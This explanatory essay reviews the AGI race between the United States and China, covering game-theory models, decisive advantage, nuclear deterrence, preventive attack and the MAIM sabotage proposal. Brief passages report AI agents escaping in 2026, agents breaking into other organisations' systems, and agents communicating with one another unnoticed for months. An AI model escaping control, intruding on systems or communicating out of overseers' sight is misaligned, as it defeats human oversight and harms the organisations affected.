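| Abraham and colleagues | All of it | None | Race |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | All of it | None | Race |
| Tan | Not modelled | None | Race |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal states | 12 percentage points | 3 percentage points | Pause, if disaster is costly enough |

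In the first three models, a state that holds back alone gives up some or all of its chance of winning without becoming any safer. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, holding back alone does reduce the risk of disaster, because a careful state might still win. Between equal states, the pausing state wins just 18 percent of the time, so the risk falls by only 3 percentage points. This is why a disaster has to be so harmful before an equal should pause alone. A state with the lead of 0.2 reduces the risk much more by pausing, from 15 to 6 percent.

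Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results would change if two racing countries were more dangerous than one. In their earlier example, the gain from racing is 1.2 and *c* is 2. If a second racer adds a further 1.5 to the cost, a country facing a racing rival gets 3.8 by restraint and 3.5 by racing. Restraint is then the dominant strategy. If *c* is only 1 and the second racer still adds 1.5, each country wants to race only if the other doesn't. This game is called chicken, after drivers who speed towards each other to see who will swerve. A country gains by convincing its rival early that it will never slow down.

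A second racer probably does add danger. If AGI doesn't immediately end the contest, either of two careless programmes could cause a disaster. If each carries an independent 15 percent risk, the chance of at least one disaster is about 28 percent. The escapes of AI agents in 2026 involved four companies, and none depended on who was going to win the race. Restraint can also help a rival to be safer. Young's *Who's Driving?* (2025) claims that network effects, in which safety investment becomes more worthwhile as others make it, can reverse the usual dynamics of an arms race.

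The first three models assume that one state's caution hardly changes the risk. This is most plausible near the end of a close race, when the rival is weeks away from deploying a system that would decide the outcome. Years earlier, a country that is ahead can probably reduce the danger meaningfully by holding back. The argument that racing is always the best reply to racing is therefore weaker for the United States today than it would be for either country at the end of a close race, provided that the American lead is real. Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that the race is a trust game because the prize is so dangerous to pursue.

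### When leaders disagree about the risk

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments hold the same view of the danger. If the governments disagree, the less worried one can decide the outcome. Suppose in their example one country believes *c* is 1 and the other believes it is 2. The first will race whatever the second does. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but it knows the first will race, so it races too.

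Agreement about the danger isn't enough either. Both countries may privately believe that *c* is 2 and still race, if each thinks the other believes it is 1. Abraham and colleagues therefore call for *common knowledge*, meaning that each side knows the risks, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Public statements help only a little. Xi Jinping has spoken of the risk of losing control of AI, but American officials may suspect he is saying so to slow them down.

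In Roussel and colleagues' model, a worried state sometimes pauses even when a complacent one races. If two equal states rate the harm from a disaster at 1 and 5, both race, because the worried one would pause alone only at a rating of at least 8.9. If the worried state has the lead of 0.2, it pauses while the complacent one races, which makes the risk of disaster 6 percent instead of 15 percent.

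Two governments may also agree that an AI disaster would be terrible, while each thinks that only the other's AI is likely to cause one. Tan calls the resulting pressure to race the "saviour premium". This is the argument that careful people should build AGI before careless ones do, applied to states. In Tan's example, a state thinks its own system is 80 percent safe and its rival's only 60 percent. This raises the advantage of going first from 14 to 34, and the extra 20 comes from preventing the rival's more dangerous deployment. The size of the disaster matters again, but here a worse disaster makes both sides hurry more.

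Tan therefore doubts that a serious but survivable AI accident would stop a race, and thinks it could speed one up if each side concluded that the other had been careless. The pauses of 2026 are slight evidence against this view, since OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. But a company responsible for such a break-in faces penalties that its competitors don't, and Tan expects penalties of that kind to work.

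Some experts dispute that speed increases the danger. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating AGI development could enhance strategic stability. Abraham and colleagues count great-power instability as part of *c*, so if Kreps is right, *c* is lower than they suppose. A negative *c* would make racing the best choice for both countries, though they consider this implausible.

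### When domestic politics decides

A state's preferences are those of the people who act for it. A 2023 Time essay, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, made a similar point about companies, arguing that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a great deal. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this kind of competition within a country. Their example is an American governing party that faces a presidential election every four years and may make short-term choices that harm the country in the long run.

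A leader's payoffs can differ from the country's, and this can change the game. Suppose *c* is 2 for the country, which puts it in a trust game. If the president expects half of that cost to fall on later administrations and ignores that half, the president acts as if *c* were 1, and racing becomes the dominant strategy again. A leader may also have private reasons to hurry. One reader of the LessWrong post suggested that a powerful person might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely.

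Voters could push a government toward caution. In a Future of Life Institute poll cited by Roussel and colleagues, 64 percent of Americans thought that superintelligence should not be developed until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that position, but the LessWrong post cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. If such voters punished a president for taking risks, the president would have to give more weight to the danger. But AI has decided few elections so far, and a candidate can also promise to beat China.

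## What would the first to build AGI gain, and for how long?

In the game-theory models, how hard a state should race depends on the gap between what the winner and the loser get, which the modellers mostly choose for illustration. People who think the gap is enormous usually expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage. Nick Bostrom defined this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an advantage large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination".

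### The argument for a decisive advantage

The argument has four steps.

1. AI that can do AI research speeds up progress, so a small lead in time becomes a large lead in capability.
2. The leader uses its better AI to design new weapons and to make its economy grow.
3. The weapons and the wealth allow it to defeat its rivals or frighten them into giving way, even if they have nuclear weapons.
4. It uses this power before the others catch up, and its lead becomes permanent.

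Bostrom's case depends mostly on the speed of research. He compares the gap between the leading projects with the time AI takes to get from human level to far beyond it. If this transition takes days, the first project finishes before the second starts. If it takes decades, several projects go through it together and none dominates. In one of his intermediate examples, the transition takes a year and the leader is six months ahead. Progress is fairly slow for nine months and explosive for the last three. The leader reaches superintelligence after 12 months, three months before its rival's explosive phase begins.

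In an online discussion of this argument (KatjaGrace, 2014, *Superintelligence 7*), the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else. Without such fast change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He thought an economically dominant company was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing the world's resources.

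Leopold Aschenbrenner largely assumes the acceleration and focuses on weapons. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*, he imagines a billion automated scientists fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade. He mainly compares this to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves very quickly.

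The Gulf War shows that better technology can defeat a large army. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition already had its equipment when it arrived. A country a year ahead in AI would still have to build the weapons it had designed.

### How far ahead could the leader get?

*Against racing to AGI* questions whether any single advance would be decisive. If AI progress came in numbered levels, a country with level 30 might dominate one with level 15 but not one with level 29. To dominate, the leader would have to be many levels ahead of its closest rival. That is hard if each level costs more than the last, because the laggard is still making the cheaper advances.

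Sceptics add that a single project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. A few nations became very powerful during the Industrial Revolution, but there were always several, and they kept each other in check. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, sets out this view in order to argue against it. Requiring a project to out-innovate the whole world does seem too demanding. A project that keeps its own discoveries secret can still use everything others publish, so it can pull ahead with fewer innovations than the rest of the world combined.

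A lead could also widen through economic growth. When two countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines what would happen if growth kept accelerating after AGI. Suppose two economies are the same size, and one starts its AI boom a year before the other. If both double every year once their booms start, the leader becomes twice as large as the laggard and stays that way. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the last, starting at 12 months, the leader has grown sixteenfold after 22.5 months and is nearly nine times as large as the laggard.

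Forethought concludes that the leading country could eventually produce more than 99 percent of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to. The analysis leaves out forceful intervention by other countries. Growth must also slow once it reaches physical limits, and a country that is behind but still growing can then catch up.

RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that reinforces itself. To gain one, a country needs capable AI, but it also has to use that AI in the real economy and reinvest the proceeds. A laboratory with a superb model that few businesses use would not start this cycle.

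### The advantages of coming second

A developer that is behind can save money and effort by using what others have already done. If the leader tried five approaches at $2 billion each before finding one that worked, a rival that knows which one worked can spend $2 billion instead of $10 billion. The rival can also train its model on answers from the leader's model, hire the leader's former staff, and build on models that other developers have released openly.

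A rival can also catch up by stealing the leader's work. *Against racing to AGI* describes a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would keep out the best-resourced states even if they made an operation a top priority. AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three in 2025, and reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. Aschenbrenner was even more pessimistic in 2024, when he thought China could easily infiltrate American laboratories and that someone could explain the essential recipe for AGI in an hour's phone call. The allied lead he wants therefore depends on much better security.

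How much a rival gains by stealing from the leader depends on what it steals. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of Forethought's essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, points out that leaks and spying happen at an ordinary human pace. If the leader's research is running at 100 times its old speed, stolen documents that are a month old are behind by more than eight years of research at the old speed. But a rival that steals an AI system capable of doing research can use it to speed up its own work. Aschenbrenner fears that China could start its own intelligence explosion with such a system and overtake the United States by being less cautious. China would still need enough compute to run the system at scale.

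Following the leader costs less than leading, but it is the better position only if the savings are worth more than what the leader gains by being first. That can happen in a market, where the follower avoids the leader's failed experiments and sees which products sell. A follower can also learn from the leader's accidents, if they are small enough for both to survive. The savings are worth nothing if the leader crosses a threshold that gives it control over everyone else.

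Drafting also works best for a laggard close behind. Bostrom, who uses the cycling comparison too, notes that a leader far enough ahead may be working with technology so different that its rivals can't use its latest improvements. The leader can also stop publishing and refuse to sell outsiders access to its best models.

### From designs to weapons

A superintelligent system could produce a good design for a drone swarm in an afternoon, but people would still have to build the factories. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the Perry World House collection, emphasises that many small decisions separate an idea from a working weapon, and that the people who make them have conflicting interests and information nobody else has. The armed forces then have to reorganise and train. Fearon suspects that AGI's greatest military benefits may go to whichever country uses it to make its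 defence industry far more efficient. He thinks a country's ability to do that depends more on its government and society than on AI.

Aschenbrenner expects robots to remove much of this delay by building more robot factories, until the leader can produce interceptors by the million and drones by the billion. He also thinks some weapons would need little industry. An early superintelligence might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking them, or threaten the enemy's leaders with a fairly small number of drones.

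Slow production delays the leader's military superiority but doesn't by itself cancel it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader gets AGI a year before its rival, and that each needs three months to design a new weapon and 18 to build it. Counting from the leader's AGI, the leader has the weapon at month 21 and the rival at month 33, so the leader still has a year of superiority. But if the rival discovers the plan at month 10 and can protect its forces in six months, it is ready at month 16, and the leader's weapon is obsolete when it arrives. If robot factories cut the building time to six months, the leader has the weapon at month 9 and has seven months of superiority before the rival's protection is in place.

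### Could superintelligence defeat nuclear weapons?

The rival's cheapest protection may be the nuclear weapons it already has. Before 1945, a country's ability to resist invasion depended on the size of its army and economy, or those of its allies. Fearon compares a conflict between great powers in that world to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can hold out against a stronger one. North Korea's population is 7 percent of America's and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. On this view, even a country that AGI had made vastly richer could not safely invade a nuclear rival.

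The leader could escape this only by destroying the rival's nuclear weapons before launch or intercepting nearly all of them. Rodriguez, introducing an interview on the subject, adds a third possibility, disabling the networks that carry the order to fire.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do much of this. Better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missile launchers, and factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, relies on less exotic technology: satellites that track submarines and mobile launchers, missile defences in space, and more accurate missiles. Engineers know how these systems would work, but the systems are too expensive or too slow to deploy at the necessary scale. AI-assisted research might make them cheaper or faster to deploy. AI Frontiers'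 *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* predicts that AI will begin changing the balance by the mid-2030s.

A first strike is difficult even with very reliable weapons, and missile defence can greatly improve its odds. Suppose the rival has 200 nuclear weapons and the leader can destroy each with 99 percent reliability. If failures are independent, the leader has only a 13 percent chance of destroying all 200. If interceptors then have a 90 percent chance of stopping each surviving weapon, the chance that nothing gets through rises to 82 percent, which still leaves an 18 percent chance that at least one nuclear weapon hits the leader's territory. Real failures would not be independent, since a single mistake about how the rival hides its submarines could leave all of them intact.

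Fearon argues that the rival would have many ways to make the leader's attack less likely to succeed. It could add decoys, move its launchers at random, and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the rival could keep them in large lakes. If missile defence became nearly perfect, the rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's cities. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences couldn't stop, apparently in part because of American work on such defences. The leader could never rehearse the whole attack, so its government would have to rely on a simulation and risk losing its cities if the simulation was wrong.

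Fearon's argument is the stronger one when the rival has time to respond. Satellite constellations and space-based interceptors are also hard to hide, so a rival would probably see the threat coming. His case is weaker if the leader moves before the rival has rearranged its forces, or if AI can attack in ways that nobody has thought to guard against. He concedes that nuclear weapons would not protect a country against an AI that could control the minds of its generals. He also warns that the countermeasures could themselves be dangerous. Smuggled bombs, for example, would surely be less safe than missiles in silos.

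A commentary published by LawAI argues that this uncertainty creates a dilemma for supporters of the race. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner won't rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to strike back, which endangers everyone no matter who wins.

Countries without nuclear weapons can't count on this protection unless a nuclear-armed ally is willing to use its weapons to defend them. Fearon accepts that the first army to use AGI well might seize territory from them, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. It might also win limited conflicts with nuclear powers over places those powers care less about. He mentions that China could use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Such gains would matter greatly to the people living in those places, but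 they fall far short of world domination.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through the whole economy than by inventing them first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine-based manufacturing across many American industries. The country had plenty of ordinary engineers who could install and adapt the machines.

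Ding and Allan Dafoe have applied this reasoning to military power. According to *Against racing to AGI*, they think a country is unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance, because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons.

If this is right, a country could build AGI second and still gain more from it. Suppose the first country builds AGI a year earlier, but its businesses take ten years to adopt it widely, while the second country's take six. The second country would reach widespread use in year seven, three years before the first. With its AI Plus programme, China is betting on fast, widespread adoption.

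Ding's history may be a poor guide to AGI, though. Electricity spread slowly partly because companies had to redesign factories and retrain workers, whereas AGI could do much of the redesigning itself. Companies would still need to trust AGI, and governments would need to permit it, but those delays could be much shorter than the decades electricity took.

### "Then what?"

Suppose the leader does have AGI to itself for a year. The essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks supporters of the race what they would do with it. Everyone else would know that AGI was possible and would have strong reasons to hurry. The leader would have to stop them or watch them catch up, as the United States watched the Soviet Union do after 1945.

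The first country to build AGI could hack its rival's AI programme. To stop the programme for good, it would have to keep breaking in as the rival rebuilt its systems and improved its defences, without provoking a war. It could ask the United Nations to ban other countries' AGI and enforce the ban with air strikes. That would require a president willing to bomb mainland China, and China has a veto in the Security Council. It could share or license its AGI to placate the rival, which would end its monopoly. Or it could leave the rival alone and enjoy a year of rapid growth until the rival built its own AGI.

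Gwern suspects that governments would avoid the hard choices and settle for an easier stopgap. He doesn't accept the answer that the AGI will come up with a plan, because any plan that could work might well be one the government had already refused to carry out. He also asks who would decide. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* observes that, by default, the governing board of the first project would have ultimate authority over its AGI. People who support racing because they trust their country's institutions may find that a company's directors have the power instead.

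Aschenbrenner's answer to Gwern is that once the United States and its allies were clearly going to win, they would offer China a deal. They would promise not to interfere in its affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. He thinks China would agree because it would know it couldn't win. The lead would also be useful before any deal, since a country two years ahead could spend six months on safety and stay in front, which a lead of two months wouldn't allow.

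That second use doesn't depend on stopping the rival permanently, so Gwern's challenge largely doesn't apply to it. The deal is harder to defend. A nuclear-armed China can refuse it if the lead is not decisive, because coercion works poorly against such a state when its vital interests are at stake. If the lead is decisive, China has little reason to believe a promise that nobody could make the United States keep. The offer is most credible in between, when the trailing state expects to lose by racing but could still punish a broken promise. China's nuclear weapons, if they survived, might therefore make a deal easier to reach.

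Aschenbrenner's precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, under which countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. But the treaty allowed the Soviet Union and China to keep the weapons they already had, so the regime is a better model for dealing with countries that have no serious AGI programme than for persuading the closest rival to stop.

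### When being first would last

A leader could stay ahead by improving its AI faster than others can copy it. AI research would have to keep accelerating well beyond human level, because if it slowed soon after reaching that level, rivals would catch up a few months later. The leader would also need to protect its models from theft and use them throughout its economy.

It could instead use a temporary superiority to stop its rivals. Its new weapons would have to be ready before the rivals could protect themselves, and reliable enough for a government to risk nuclear retaliation. The government would also have to be willing to use them or make a credible threat. Many of the people who want democracies to win the race would presumably not want a democracy to do this.

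If each of the argument's four steps had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of a lasting victory would be about 6 percent. But the steps are linked, because an AI that sped up research a hundredfold would probably also be better at designing factories, finding submarines and guarding its own secrets. Anyone who expects a very fast takeoff should therefore put the figure much higher. If progress is gradual, the first steps are already doubtful, and the winner is more likely to get some profitable months and a better negotiating position.

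## Would a rival let the leader finish?

A leader can't gain anything from AGI before building it, and a rival that expects to be dominated afterwards has a reason to interfere first. Some strategists think the threat of interference could keep the peace, because nobody would start a project that rivals were sure to wreck, while others think the threat could start a war.

### When a state would have reason to attack

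A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the Perry World House collection, gives the example of Japan in 1941, when strategic desperation led it into a disastrous war. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI would feel similarly desperate. A state that already had AGI might also attack, to stop others from getting it.

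Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would suffer 100 units of harm if a rival dominated it, and 20 units if it attacked the rival's AI programme, counting the risk of a wider war. If the state thinks the rival has a 50 percent chance of achieving domination and an attack would cut that to 20 percent, attacking prevents an expected 30 units of harm and is worthwhile. If the attack would cut the chance only to 35 percent, it prevents an expected 15 units and isn't worthwhile. Attacking also isn't worthwhile if the rival's chance is only 15 percent without an attack, because even a fully effective attack would prevent only 15 expected units.

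A government would have to believe three things to arrive at a figure like 50 percent: that AGI was close, that it would make domination possible, and that the rival would use it to dominate. It would also need to know which projects mattered and how near they were to finishing. Moving too early would risk war over a project that might have failed anyway, while waiting too long would leave the government facing the weapons it had hoped to prevent.

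China may see no need to attack. Mueller suggests its leaders might be content to follow closely, let the Americans reach AGI first and then put the technology to better use. In that case they would rather spy on American laboratories than sabotage them. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

Mueller stresses that the danger depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. Even if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect their owners, a frightened government that doesn't know or believe this could still attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, examines what makes such attacks more likely. The newsletter Import AI draws the lesson from their work that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become, which seems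 like an obvious duty, could make war more likely.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes to use this fear as a deterrent, in a system called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Schmidt and Wang had earlier urged the US government to compete harder with China. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. States that expect this have little reason to try.

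Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later restated the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). A state with the only superhuman AI scientists could develop one new weapon after another, faster than anyone could respond. An American promise to use them peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. Rivals would therefore threaten sabotage, and they could carry it out, because frontier AI depends on enormous data centres that are hard to hide or bury. Hendrycks and Khoja single out fully automated AI research as the activity to deter, because it is the most likely way to turn a small lead into a huge one. It is also a likely way to lose control of the AI, so even the leader's allies would have reason to object.

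The threats escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down before the next. To make this process safer, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss their red lines, allow some inspection, and avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

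Despite the similar name, this system works differently from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a response** | A nuclear attack | A project that could give one state dominance |
| **When the response comes** | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
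| **Main target** | The attacker's country | The AI project |
| **Whether the victim must know who struck** | Yes | No |
| **What counts as success** | No nuclear war, indefinitely | Some years without a dash for superintelligence, until states can verify restraint |

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That action shows that states do attack technology they fear, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

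Readers weren't sure whether the original paper was predicting MAIM or recommending it, a question Wildeford and Delaney raised in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A defender of the paper conceded in the comments that it could have been clearer, but said it did both. In the defender's view, states already have the means and the motive for sabotage, and they should agree to keep their projects vulnerable to one another even as the technology changes.

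### Red lines that nobody can see

A threat deters only if the other side knows what it must not do, and the state making the threat can tell when the other side has done it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that MAIM does badly on both counts. If the red line is fully automated research, rivals may have very little time to respond once a developer crosses it. Developers will also approach that line gradually. METR found that AI was already helping Anthropic to improve its models faster, and no single event marks the point at which such help becomes automation.

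Moving the line back to the models that could do such research doesn't solve the problem. A company that sets out to build a better programming assistant will probably also build a better AI researcher. Models can also improve after their initial training in ways that even their developers fail to predict. OpenAI took months to notice that its own agents could communicate with one another, so a foreign government's spies, who know less, could easily misjudge what a laboratory's systems were doing.

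Other critics share this worry. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold warns that sudden advances could catch states off guard. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments may each conclude that they would win a war. One might even enter a confrontation without realising the other had already compromised its systems.

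Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also say red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. If talks failed to make a limit clear, mild sabotage could convey it.

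This answer works better for some limits than for others. Everyone would notice an attack that shut down the power grid, even if nobody had agreed in advance how large an attack would bring retaliation. But a government may not notice that a rival has automated its research. Covert sabotage, the lowest rung of the escalation ladder, also conveys little if the victim mistakes it for a technical fault.

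MAIM's way of obtaining better information is also circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. But MIRI objects that a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see before inspections begin. The state could threaten other assets to force inspections, but that looks like blackmail and invites resistance.

MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily and would have longer to respond, but this would delay much of AI's benefit. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could eventually support earlier limits. The two sides still disagree about whether states can wait until AI research is nearly automated before trying to stop it.

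### Would sabotage deter a determined leader?

Even a rival state that saw everything the leader was doing might not be able to stop it. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so an attacker who spoils one version may set them back only a few weeks. Chips are also spread across many sites and owners. MIRI cites the computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have. In the simulated crises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. He admits his sample is small.

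Hendrycks and Khoja think he underestimates the attacker. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. A developer could protect itself by spreading out its computers, moving them underground or isolating its staff, but each measure would take time and money it needs for the race. Wildeford and Delaney agree that security is weak today but doubt it will stay weak if governments come to see AI as decisive.

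*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) makes the more basic objection that threatening to wreck a developer's programme gives it little reason to stop, especially if the attack might fail. A developer that stops gives up its programme anyway, so it loses about as much as it would in a successful attack.

Suppose a superintelligence project costs 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. Carrying on is worthwhile unless rivals have more than a 90 percent chance of stopping it. If success would be worth 1,000, that threshold rises to 99 percent. The belief that superintelligence would decide everything gives rivals their reason to attack, but it also makes the leader harder to deter.

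If the leader also expected to be punished for carrying on, through attacks on other targets that meant a loss of 30, then a 60 percent chance of stopping the project would be enough to deter it in the first case. But such attacks are the most extreme step a rival could threaten. MIRI expects that MAIM would have to rely on these threats, and that they would carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation than threats against the project alone.

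In their 2025 reply, Hendrycks and Khoja make the more modest claim that MAIM can be useful even if a state keeps trying to build superintelligence. The threat would make the attempt harder and steer developers away from the riskiest methods. A state that ignored every warning would also reveal its intentions, and others could then justify stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja still think MAIM would deter most attempts. The more modest claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open the possibility that a determined leader might finish.

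### The danger of a wider war

A state that sabotages a nuclear power has to consider the risk of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, particularly if they weren't sure that the sabotage would work. The United States could make them more reluctant to attack by promising massive retaliation, strengthening its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

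A hidden attack would be harder to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja treat this as a strength of MAIM, because a leader has to fear sabotage whether or not it could identify the culprit. They say less about the dangers of this secrecy. A government may retaliate against the wrong country, and an attacker who expects to remain anonymous may take greater risks.

Rehman and colleagues also fear that poor intelligence would lead a state to attack a project that was no threat, and they call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They say the danger of mistaken attacks comes from building superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their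 models.

States could attack each other's AI projects without having heard of MAIM. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But a doctrine can make such attacks more or less likely. If governments come to regard sabotage as legitimate self-defence, some will use it on weaker evidence than before. Agreed limits and warnings would make attacks less likely, so MAIM is probably safer than unregulated sabotage only if states adopt its cooperative parts early.

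Those parts may be hard to keep. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if developers learned to resist cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on threats of missile attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. To keep the options short of missile attack, each side has to leave its most valuable projects open to sabotage. Mueller notes that this would be difficult in the United States, where the AI industry is large, many of its parts duplicate one another, and private companies own most of it.

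Some of MAIM's critics would protect the projects instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the American AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little. This removes one reason for a rival to strike, but it wouldn't reassure a rival that fears domination, which might strike before the industry became that resilient. Mueller acknowledges in his earlier chapter that a state can't make itself as safe as possible and also reassure others by remaining vulnerable. He recommends getting better at identifying attackers, since that deters sabotage without threatening anyone.

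Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Hendrycks and Khoja think escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and don't cooperate. Mueller observes that wars between states have been rare, particularly in the past 80 years, though hostility between them has always been common. Leaders usually avoid a war when they can clearly see the harm it would do, so he worries more about small or deniable attacks that grow into large ones.

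### Could a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, whose chapter opens the Perry World House collection, thinks slowing AI development could make things worse, although most people who fear a preventive war want it to slow down. She argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when everyone knows that something powerful is coming but nobody can tell how far the others have got. Faster development would shorten this period. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other.

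Kreps also expects AGI, once it exists, to help governments avoid mistakes. A system could estimate how a rival would interpret a blockade, for example, or how sanctions would affect its economy. Governments would run their own systems but might share methods for testing them. If their forecasts became more alike, each side would know better what the other expected.

Her argument holds only if leading governments can observe one another's progress, for instance through published test results or the amount of compute in use. They must also avoid trusting the systems too much, because an error early in a chain of reasoning could lead to an escalation nobody intended. Kreps concedes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that hides it. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which is slower than what many people mean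 by fast progress.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues the opposite in the same collection. He expects computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. At that pace, he argues, companies and governments will cut corners, and a state that thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons may feel it has to strike first.

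The two views differ on how much speed adds to the danger in each year. Suppose a slow transition takes ten years and carries a 2 percent risk of war in each, for a total risk of about 18 percent. If a fast transition takes three years and raises the annual risk to 4 percent, the total falls to about 12 percent. If it raises the annual risk to 10 percent, the total is about 27 percent, and the fast transition is more dangerous. Preventive war is a response to rapid changes in relative power, so there is reason to expect a fast transition to raise the annual risk sharply.

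The Cold War also fits Kreps's argument poorly. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the Cuban missile crisis came 13 years later, so the arrival of the technology did not end the uncertainty. Much of the benefit she describes would come from openness, but states could be more open at any pace of development, and racing gives them more to hide.

### Taiwan's chips

A rival could slow American AI without attacking the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues identify Taiwan as the centre of AI chip production, and China claims the island. China could blockade or invade it, cutting off the chips that American developers need for their next data centres. China would also lose access to Taiwan's factories, but American export controls already limit the chips it can buy, so it has less to lose than it once did.

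An attack on Taiwan would be a poor way to stop a nearly complete project, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. Losing Taiwan could set developers back a long way if they needed two more years of chip deliveries to reach AGI, but it would make almost no difference if they were three months away and already had enough chips. China would therefore have to act early, when it was least certain that AGI was coming or that it would be decisive.

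China's wish to control Taiwan has little to do with AI, and a war there would do enormous harm to everyone involved. Chinese leaders' fear of American AI is more likely to affect the timing of an attack than to be the only reason for it. Conversely, if the United States and China fought over Taiwan for other reasons, Mueller expects that either might attack the other's AI industry to force concessions or to weaken its economy and armed forces.

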